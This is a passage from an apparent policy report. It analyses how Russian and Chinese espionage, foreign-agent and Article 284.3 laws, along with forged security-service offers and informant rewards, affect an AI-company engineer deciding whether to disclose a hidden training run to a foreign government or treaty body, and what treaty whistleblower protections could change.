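Article 330.1 of the Criminal Code punishes foreign agents who evade their duties, normally with up to two years in prison. Prosecutors could previously bring a case only after two administrative violations within a year, but one is now enough, The Moscow Times' *Putin signs law making it easier to prosecute foreign agents* (2025) reports. The change took effect on 26 October 2025 and also covers failing to apply for listing as a foreign agent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law amending Article 330.1 of Criminal Code clarifying foreign agents liability*. OVD-Info calculated that the change exposed to prosecution at least 168 people who had been fined once in the previous year, The New Times (2025) reported.

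The law was harsher on people who collected military information. When the FSB published its first list, they faced up to five years in prison for evading their duties as foreign agents, and they could be prosecuted without an earlier administrative penalty. The 2025 amendment concerned how many earlier violations a case requires, so it probably did not change this rule.

An ordinary first violation still leads only to a fine, so the engineer would have some warning before facing prison under Article 330.1, unlike under the treason law.

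### The comparison with American law

Russian officials have long defended these laws by pointing to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, which they call stricter than Russia's. Both countries' laws require registration, financial reports and labels on published material. FARA carries up to five years in prison, longer than the ordinary penalty under Article 330.1. When the American branch of the Russian state broadcaster RT registered under FARA in 2017, Russia responded within weeks by extending its law to foreign media.

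The comparison between Russia's law and the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) fails because they differ on who has to register. FARA covers people who act at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, and do things such as lobbying or publicity on its behalf. Critics say "request" is vague, but FARA still requires some agency relationship. Russia's law requires only foreign support or influence, and officials could find no foreign funding for 96 per cent of those listed in 2025.

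Unlike Russia's law, the US Foreign Agents Registration Act doesn't bar registered agents from teaching or bidding for public contracts. If someone refuses to register, the US Justice Department has to go to court to compel them, whereas Russia's Justice Ministry adds the person to its register itself, and the person has to sue to challenge the listing.

### Rulings that Russia no longer follows

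In June 2022, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the 2012 law and its amendments. It found that the restrictions were neither properly "prescribed by law" nor "necessary in a democratic society", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the court said the legislation bore the "hallmarks of a totalitarian regime".

These rulings give the engineer no practical protection. Russia left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in March 2022, and its parliament then decided that the country would not carry out later judgments. The court can still hear complaints about events before 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Law 255-FZ took effect 11 weeks later, so anyone listed under it has to rely on Russian courts.

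### The crime of helping foreign bodies

On 17 March 2023 the International Criminal Court (ICC), which Russia has never joined, issued arrest warrants for President Putin and his children's rights commissioner. The speaker of the Duma proposed a new criminal offence in response, and Putin signed it into law on 28 April.

Article 284.3 punishes people who help carry out decisions by "international organisations in which the Russian Federation does not participate, or foreign state bodies" on prosecuting Russian officials for their official work, or soldiers and volunteer fighters for their service. The penalty is a fine of 300,000 to 1 million roubles or up to five years in prison. Courts can also ban the offender from certain jobs, according to TASS's *New law sets penalty for complying with illegal decisions of international organizations*.

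The sentence is ambiguous in Russian. The words about criminal prosecution may describe the decisions of both foreign state bodies and international organisations that Russia hasn't joined, or only those of foreign state bodies. If they describe only the decisions of foreign state bodies, it is a crime to help with *any* decision of such an organisation. Two days before the signing, TASS reported in *Senators approve law giving 5 years in jail* that the bill covered "any rulings" of these organisations, but this doesn't settle which reading is correct.

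In *Criminal Liability for Assisting in the Execution of Decisions of International Organizations* (2024), Skoblikov, a criminal lawyer at the Russian Academy of Sciences, argues for the narrow reading. The timing suggests that the ICC warrants prompted the provision. It first appeared in a table of amendments on 17 April 2023, a day before the Duma's final vote, in a bill that had originally concerned sabotage. The wide reading would also have absurd results. Russian companies routinely agree to settle trade disputes before foreign arbitration bodies, and paying an award could become a crime. A Russian living in Paris could be guilty of helping to carry out a Strasbourg judgment against France.

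The 2025 change to the foreign-agent law further supports his argument. It allows listing as a foreign agent for helping with decisions of organisations Russia hasn't joined, but only where the conduct isn't already a crime under Article 284.3. If that article covered every such decision, this part of the new rule would never apply. A court could still choose the wide reading, and OVD-Info called the article "very broad" when it passed, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Tighten Punishments on Dissent* (2023).

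Skoblikov's colleagues knew of no case under Article 284.3 when he wrote, and no prosecution seems to have become public since. He warns that new crimes are slow to appear in official statistics, so there may have been some cases.

### The engineer and two treaty bodies

Suppose the Moscow engineer sends records of the hidden training run to an international body that enforces an AI agreement. Russia may or may not be a member. If it isn't, it can't break the agreement, but the members might still pay for evidence of a large Russian run, for instance to find out who supplied the chips.

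Article 284.3 applies only to conduct that isn't treason, espionage or confidential cooperation. The 2025 ground for listing applies only to conduct that isn't any of those three crimes or a crime under Article 284.3.

| Law | Russia is a member | Russia is not a member |
|---|---|---|
| Treason, classified records | Applies, unless Russian law permits the disclosure | Applies |
| Treason, unclassified records | Prosecutors must show that the body acts against Russia's security, which is awkward to argue | The same test, but easier to meet |
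| Article 284.3 | Doesn't cover the body's own decisions | Narrow reading: only decisions to prosecute Russian officials or fighters. Wide reading: any decision |
| Listing for helping with decisions | Doesn't cover the body's own decisions | Applies if the decision is directed against Russia's security |
| Listing on other grounds | Possible | Possible |

If Russia is a member, the engineer has a good defence to most charges over unclassified records, because Moscow would have to claim that a body it chose to join was working against its security. But membership is no defence to a charge of passing on state secrets. It also does not prevent the engineer from being listed as a foreign agent, because the foreign-agent law treats every international organisation as a foreign source, including those Russia belongs to.

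The body may also share the evidence with a member state. If that state then charges the Russian official who ordered the run, Russian prosecutors could say that the engineer helped a foreign state body with a prosecution, which Article 284.3 covers on either reading. The engineer could reply that the crime has to be intentional, and that nobody had decided to prosecute anyone when the records were sent.

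If Russia is not a member of the body, the word "decision" matters most, because an unsolicited tip doesn't help to carry out a decision the body hasn't made. If the body has decided to investigate Russian data centres and has publicly asked for evidence, sending the records would help carry out that decision. This still isn't a crime on the narrow reading of Article 284.3, because an investigation into computing isn't a criminal prosecution, but on the wide reading the engineer could go to prison for up to five years. The Justice Ministry could list the engineer on either reading if it considered the investigation a threat to Russia's security.

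Sending the evidence through a foreign non-governmental group adds another risk. Russia can label such a group "undesirable" without going to court, and Russian citizens can then be punished for contact with it, according to *Civil society conditions in Russia* by the Norwegian environmental group Naturvernforbundet.

Membership can also change, and neither Article 284.3 nor the foreign-agent law specifies whether Russia "participates" in a body if it has signed the treaty without ratifying it, or has suspended its role. Skoblikov treats the Strasbourg court as an organisation in which Russia no longer participates, although it did for more than two decades. A government might likewise leave the AI agreement if its hidden training run was about to be exposed. Leaving shouldn't make the engineer's earlier disclosure a crime under Article 284.3, but the engineer would take a new risk by answering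 further questions from the agreement's body.

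## How these laws change an AI employee's choice

China and Russia both make it dangerous for an AI employee to answer a foreign government's reward offer. China pays colleagues to report the employee to a hotline and can keep AI researchers from leaving the country. Russia has longer minimum sentences than China, and its security service has posed as a foreign buyer. Each measure raises the reward a foreign government would have to offer for honest evidence of a hidden training run.

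### The two countries compared

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for tips | From under 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No published payment scale for tips about spies |
| Duty to report | Yes, for individuals and organisations | Not for treason; only for some terrorist crimes and sabotage |
| Leniency | Officials may reduce or waive punishment | Officials must release an offender who meets the conditions, but they judge whether the conditions are met |
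| Need for a classified secret | No; unpublished "intelligence" is enough | No, if prosecutors show help with activity against Russia's security |
| Maximum penalty | Death | Life in prison |
| Forged offers | None publicly confirmed | Court verdicts confirm that FSB officers have posed as Ukrainians |
| Travel control | Exit bans, and a reported approval rule for leading AI staff and some of their families | Limits on people with access to state secrets |

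The maximum penalties are a poor guide to what the engineer would face, because Russia would be harsher than China on sending unclassified records, even though only China can impose a death sentence. A Russian court that called the act treason would start from 12 years in prison. A Chinese court would start from five years or less, and would go higher if officials found serious harm.

China gives more people a reason to report the engineer than Russia does, but the FSB doesn't need a colleague's tip if one of its officers is reading the engineer's messages.

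### The same conduct under American law

The United States also imprisons employees who sell a company's secrets to a rival state. According to U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, anyone who steals or passes on a trade secret, knowing or intending that this will benefit a foreign government, faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, copied files about Google's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of each crime, but in August the judge threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. The judge said the evidence only suggested that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's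 *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year for the thefts, Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports. Ding is appealing. An American engineer who answered a Chinese ministry's reward offer could hardly use the same defence, because the buyer would be the government itself.

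American law does protect employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, according to U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*. This exception does not cover disclosure to a foreign ministry or an international treaty body. An American engineer would therefore have much the same problem as one in Hangzhou or Moscow if the U.S. government itself had ordered the hidden training run. If the records were classified, the harsher espionage laws would also apply.

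### How large a reward would have to be

Suppose the engineer cares only about money and can put a price on going to prison. Let *R* be the reward, *p* the chance of being paid, *L* the loss if caught, and *d* the chance of being caught. Answering the offer pays if

*pR* > *dL*

The break-even reward, the smallest that makes answering worthwhile, is therefore *dL*/*p*. This formula leaves out conscience and any reward for reporting, which are added back below.

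The chance of being caught has two parts. The security service may discover the engineer by its own means, with chance *d₀*. There may also be *n* people who could notice something, each of whom reports it with chance *h*. The engineer escapes only if the service misses the contact and every one of those people keeps quiet, so

*d* = 1 − (1 − *d₀*)(1 − *h*)ⁿ

No one has measured these quantities for AI employees, so the numbers here are illustrative. If *d₀* is 0.10, *p* is 0.5 and *L* is $5 million, the break-even reward is $1 million when nobody else could notice. If four other people could notice, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that all four stay silent is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The engineer's chance of being caught then rises from 0.10 to 0.27, and the break-even reward rises to about $2.7 million.

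Forged offers worsen the engineer's odds more. Suppose half of all offers come from security officers, and answering one of those always leads to arrest. The other half are genuine and still carry the original 27 per cent risk, so the overall risk of arrest is 63 per cent. The chance of being paid halves to 25 per cent, because officers don't pay.

| Situation | Chance of being caught | Chance of being paid | Break-even reward |
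|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby could notice | 0.10 | 0.50 | $1 million |
| Four people could notice | 0.27 | 0.50 | $2.7 million |
| Four people could notice, and half of all offers are forged | 0.63 | 0.25 | $12.7 million |

An offer of $3 million, the figure used earlier for the engineer, would be just enough in the second situation and far too little in the third.

The algebra also shows why forgeries matter so much. If a fraction *f* of offers are forged, the break-even reward is

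(*L*/*p*) × (*d* + *f*/(1 − *f*))

where *p* and *d* are the chances for a genuine offer. *L*/*p* is $10 million here. Since *d* can't exceed 1, colleagues alone can never push the break-even above $10 million, even if one of them is certain to call the hotline. The term for forgeries has no such ceiling. If one offer in ten is forged, the break-even is about $3.8 million, but if nine in ten are forged it is about $93 million.

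The engineer's choice depends on what share of offers they expect to be fake. The FSB doesn't have to send out thousands of fake offers if a few well-publicised arrests persuade people that most offers are fake. The same fear could deter engineers in China, even without a confirmed case there.

The loss also differs between the two countries. If the engineer counts each year in prison as a loss of $1 million, then *L* = $5 million corresponds to a five-year sentence in China. Russia's 12-year minimum for treason would raise *L* to $12 million and the break-even reward in the second situation from $2.7 million to $6.4 million, before counting any forgeries.

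### Adding conscience and leniency

Some people would answer because they think the training run is dangerous. Let *V* be the sum they would give up to see it exposed. If the evidence is as likely to get through as the payment, the break-even reward falls by *V*. In the second situation, an engineer who valued exposure at $2.7 million would send the evidence for nothing. If half the offers were forged, the same engineer would still want $10 million. An engineer may instead feel loyal to the country or to the colleagues who would suffer, which makes *V* negative.

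The reporting reward barely changes the engineer's own choice. An engineer who answers the offer gives up the $14,000 they could collect from the MSS by reporting it, which adds only $28,000 to the break-even. But China's payments can motivate reports from bystanders, who have nothing to sell and much less to lose.

Leniency for those who confess can lower or raise the engineer's break-even. If the engineer expects to be able to confess later, and this halves the expected loss, the break-even falls from $2.7 million to $1.3 million. Halving the loss is a generous assumption, because officials in both countries have much less reason to forgive someone whose evidence has already gone abroad. But if the engineer has an accomplice, the accomplice can also seek leniency. A 30 per cent chance that the accomplice confesses raises the engineer's chance of being caught to 0.49 and the break-even to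 $4.9 million. With both effects included, the break-even is $2.4 million, close to the original $2.7 million. With other numbers, either effect could be the larger one.

The simple formula probably overstates the foreign government's chances of recruiting the engineer. It assumes the engineer keeps the foreign government's payment after an arrest, though both countries can confiscate it. If the engineer loses the payment whenever caught, the break-even in the second situation is $3.6 million, so the $3 million offer is too low. The formula also treats a 27 per cent chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1.35 million, whereas most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid risking prison. Where execution is a real possibility, it is hard to say what *L* would mean.

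### Why people inform on one another

The formula gives each bystander the same fixed chance of reporting. The sociologist Bergemann gives good reasons to doubt this in *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017). The paper compares two ways repressive governments obtain denunciations. They can use threats or rewards, or they can accept reports and let people use them against neighbours they dislike.

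His first test comes from the Spanish Inquisition, which hunted Christian converts from Judaism who secretly kept Jewish practices. Until 1500, inquisitors promised that people could escape the worst punishments if they confessed and told everything they knew about others within a grace period, usually 30 days. In 1500 they dropped that promise and left the rest of the system alone. Bergemann took a file of 554 denunciations from the region of Soria, removed those made by Jews, whom the promise hadn't affected, and coded the rest.

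During the grace period, 48 per cent of denouncers accused someone from their own village, compared with 63 per cent afterwards. The share who accused more than one person fell from 23 to 13 per cent. Dead people were the targets of 25 per cent of denunciations before 1500 and 5 per cent after. Accusing a dead neighbour shows the inquisitor that you are cooperating, but it is useless for taking revenge.

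The second test uses Russian records from 1613 to 1649, when subjects had to report treason against the tsar. In practice, officials neither paid people for reporting nor punished them for silence, and they sometimes jailed or tortured the person who reported. Free people still made 234 of the denunciations that Bergemann analysed. Another 177 came from prisoners, or people being arrested or beaten, who hoped to improve their situation. Officials judged 28 per cent of the free people's reports to be false, against 74 per cent of the prisoners'. Nearly a third of the prisoners' reports never named anybody.

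These records are old and incomplete, and officials used crude methods to decide what was false. Prisoners may also have been more willing to lie than other people. They hoped to be released, so the 74 per cent figure is better evidence about leniency for detained suspects than about cash for callers. It raises a concern about China's practice of rewarding offenders who expose others, since an engineer under arrest would have a strong motive to name people.

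The main lesson for the formula is that *h* doesn't fall to zero when the money disappears. A Russian engineer's rival for promotion may call the FSB even without a published payment. If each bystander's chance of reporting were 2 per cent in Russia, against 5 per cent in China, the break-even reward in Russia would still be $1.7 million, compared with $1 million if nobody could notice. Bergemann argues that voluntary systems control people more effectively, because they cost less and people direct their anger at their neighbours instead of the state. He notes that Nazi Germany had about one Gestapo officer for every 10,000 residents, while the Soviet Union, which relied on coercion, had one secret police officer for every 500. That comparison is suggestive at best, since the two states differed in many other ways.

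Some people are also more likely to report than others. In both of Bergemann's cases, voluntary denouncers tended to pick people close to them, and somewhat more often people of their own rank, although the differences in rank were mostly too small to be reliable. An engineer might therefore have more to fear from a close colleague than from a security guard. But members of a close team can also protect each other. In The Wire's *See something say something the science of speaking out*, Bergemann says the decision to report depends on a person's loyalties and on whether they expect rewards or retaliation, from their peers as well as from the authorities.

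The formula assumes that bystanders decide separately, but they also influence one another. If all four notice the same clue and think alike, they may all call or all stay silent. In the extreme case, they act as one person, the engineer's chance of being caught falls from 0.27 to about 0.15, and the break-even drops to $1.5 million. China's rule favouring the first registered informant tends to raise the chance of being caught, because it gives each of the four a reason to call before the others.

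### Leniency and distrust between accomplices

Economists have studied leniency most closely in cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Many countries reduce or cancel the fine for the first company to confess. Two colleagues who have both answered a foreign offer are in a similar position to cartel members, because both are safe as long as neither talks.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports a laboratory test of such policies. Participants were paired anonymously to play companies, and each pair could agree on a price before each player set their own. If both competed, they earned 100 points each. If both kept to the best cartel price, they earned 180 each, but a player who secretly undercut their partner could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. Different groups played under four sets of rules: no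 enforcement, fines, fines with leniency for the first to report, and fines with a reward for reporting.

Fines reduced the number of cartels, and leniency reduced it further. Rewards had the strongest effect, bringing prices down to the competitive level. Some participants still formed cartels when a reward was on offer, but mainly to report their partner and collect it. Paying for tips about spies could, in principle, create the same incentive: an employee could talk a colleague into answering a foreign offer and then call the hotline. China's rules penalise informants who invent facts to frame someone, but this employee would be reporting contact that really took place.

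But in an earlier single-round experiment with three companies, Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found that rewards deterred no better than leniency. Bigoni and colleagues think the results differ because a repeated game gives participants time to learn. If so, a reward that employees have never seen anyone collect may be less effective than one with a known record of payments.

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment in which a high fine combined with leniency deterred strongly even if the authorities had no chance of discovering the cartel by themselves, because participants feared that their partner would confess. This contradicts the assumption that the size of the loss (*L*) and the chance of being caught (*d*) are independent. A heavier sentence gives an accomplice more to gain by confessing first, so raising *L* also raises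 *d*. Long Russian sentences combined with a promise of release could therefore deter *joint* disclosures more than the formula suggests.

Evidence from real companies is weaker. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) analysed 20 years of American cartel cases and found patterns consistent with leniency improving both deterrence and detection. Levenstein and Suslow examined more than 500 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that a stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer forming. Neither study could observe undetected cartels. If leniency mostly stops people from conspiring, an engineer's natural response is to tell no one and act alone, so that there is no accomplice who could report them.

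Companies that confess can also rely on a published policy and on courts, while people who confess to a security service have fewer ways to make it keep its promises. Inquisitors in Valencia tried 88 per cent of the people who had cooperated during the Inquisition's grace period, years after they had done so, according to a figure Bergemann cites. The inquisitors could claim that a person had held something back, and they used the earlier confession as evidence. This practice was common knowledge by 1500. A Chinese or Russian engineer who suspects something similar will put little value on an offer of leniency, and may keep working with a foreign government because confessing looks no safer.

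### Too many poor tips

One objection to paying informants is that money attracts people with nothing useful to report, who then waste investigators' time. The psychologists Jessica Swanner and Denise Beike tested whether people would falsely claim that someone else had confessed to them. An incentive produced more false statements, though they had expected it to produce more true ones, according to University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information*. Beike said the incentive had brought forward "not the reluctant informant, but the opportunistic".

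The problem is worse when real offenders are rare. If one of a company's 1,000 employees had answered a foreign offer, and each of the others had a 2 per cent chance of being wrongly reported, officers would receive about 20 false names and perhaps one true one. If they had time to check only half of the tips, each bystander's effective chance of exposing the engineer would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the break-even reward would drop from $2.7 million to $1.9 million.

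One reply is that China pays only for tips it has confirmed, which should discourage deliberate liars. Another is that a state that wants obedience may not mind the false tips. Bergemann argues that unpredictable denunciation makes everyone careful, because anyone could be next. On that view, false tips harm the 20 innocent employees but also deter the engineer, even though officers solve fewer cases.

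The foreign government would also struggle to separate honest claims from false ones. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) identifies two problems that any whistleblower programme has to solve, attracting tips and processing them. An offer of several million dollars would lead swindlers to submit invented training records, and a hostile security service could submit fakes too. If false claims delayed or hid enough honest ones to cut the chance of payment from 0.5 to 0.25, the break-even reward would double to $5.3 million. Raising the reward to that level would attract even more false claims.

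### Paying more

Any large government could afford a reward of $12.7 million. According to Baker and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. A reward office could likewise publish yearly totals without naming anyone, which might persuade some people that it does pay.

But a bigger sum doesn't prove that an offer is genuine, since the FSB can promise $12.7 million as easily as $3 million. A larger genuine reward may make forgeries more effective, because people would no longer find a very large sum suspicious. If the share of forgeries that the engineer expects increases from a half to three-quarters, the break-even reward rises from $12.7 million to about $33 million, and the foreign government would have to raise its offer again.

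Larger rewards also don't protect the engineer from prison. They compensate for that risk in advance, but the money is worth little to someone who has been arrested and whose family can't reach it.

### Resettlement and staff already abroad

Resettlement would reduce the loss itself. Scher and Thiergart propose guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimate that both could be ready in under a year. If resettlement cut the engineer's loss from $5 million to $1 million, the break-even reward with genuine offers would fall from $2.7 million to about $500,000. The remaining $1 million would reflect a lost career and separation from relatives.

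If half the offers were forged, the figure would fall only from $12.7 million to $10.5 million. When someone answers a message that the FSB itself sent, the FSB arrests them before any foreign government knows there is someone to rescue. Resettlement also fails if travel controls keep the engineer in the country.

Employees who are already abroad avoid much of this. They can walk into a ministry building, which is very hard to fake, and they have no border to cross. For someone facing a 5 per cent chance of discovery and a loss of $2 million, mostly through relatives at home, the break-even reward would be only $200,000. A reward office would probably get more per dollar from these people than from anyone inside China or Russia.

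A foreign intelligence service might not learn much from people abroad. A government that was hiding a training run could keep everyone who worked on it at home, so people abroad would tend to have old knowledge or rumours. They may remember a conversation but have no records. Their relatives at home remain exposed, and if only one member of a small team is travelling when the secret comes out, investigators have an obvious suspect. The number of potential sources is also small. The notes to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimate that the world's top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. The notes count this as an advantage because inspectors could keep track of a good share of them, but a security service could do so too.

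The routine visits in Baker and colleagues' cooperative programme would give more people a safe moment to talk. They suggest making every visit the same length to hide who talked. They admit that sending every employee may be impractical for the largest companies, some of which have around 100,000. If the state being inspected chooses who goes, it can leave out the people who know something worth reporting.

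### Treaty promises not to punish informants

The remaining remedy is to make the disclosure legal. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, argued for this in nuclear disarmament. Under what he called "societal verification", whole communities would watch for violations alongside specialist inspectors, and the main form of this would be citizens' reporting. In a text published by LASG, a disarmament group in New Mexico, he called for a treaty clause giving every citizen the right and the civic duty to report attempted violations to an international authority. Each member country would also have to write that right and duty into its national law.

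Rotblat's proposal would reverse the duty in China's Counter-Espionage Law, so that a colleague who now has to report the engineer would have to report the training run instead. The FSB would also find it harder to pose as the recipient of a disclosure than under the other remedies, because the recipient would be a known international office rather than a secret buyer.

The draft treaty on superintelligence has the most detailed recent version of these protections. It covers anyone who in good faith gives the treaty's organisation or any member state credible information about a violation, as well as their relatives and close associates. Member states may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison these people, or restrict their movement. Confidentiality agreements that would stop them from speaking are void. Member states must offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe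 transit. Punishing an informant is itself a violation of the treaty.

Such a clause reduces *L* in the formula. If the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the government will respect it, the expected loss halves and the break-even reward falls from $2.7 million to $1.3 million. But a government that has ordered a forbidden training run has already committed a much more serious violation than imprisoning the engineer, so the clause may do little to deter it. The clause still has some value, because other members may find it easier to prove that a known researcher has vanished into prison than that a hidden data centre exists. Secret trials and a charge of tax fraud would make even that difficult to prove.

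Several details of the draft would also worry a careful engineer. Its technical body must protect informants' identities, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A tip about a Chinese training run would therefore reach the Chinese government, and even if it omitted the informant's name, its content might identify them in a team of 30 people. The engineer's home state may oversee interviews with staff. Inspecting a suspected site requires the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, so China could block an inspection that the engineer had risked prison to bring about. The engineer could avoid some of these problems by reporting directly to the American government, which the draft allows, but that would look most like espionage if the clause fails.

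The draft also does not list the espionage and secrecy laws that members would have to change. Rotblat's insistence on national legislation is stronger on this point, because a Chinese or Russian judge would apply the criminal code. The draft protects people who inform "a Party", and if Russia had joined, an FSB officer who posed as a foreigner to make a forged offer would be an agent of a Party. Read literally, the clause would protect an engineer who fell for the trick. It is hard to imagine a Moscow court accepting that argument.

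A treaty clause would work best where a company had hidden the training run from its own government. That government could punish the company, show the other members that it was complying with the treaty, and leave the engineer unpunished. But such an engineer might have been able to report the company at home instead of answering a foreign offer.
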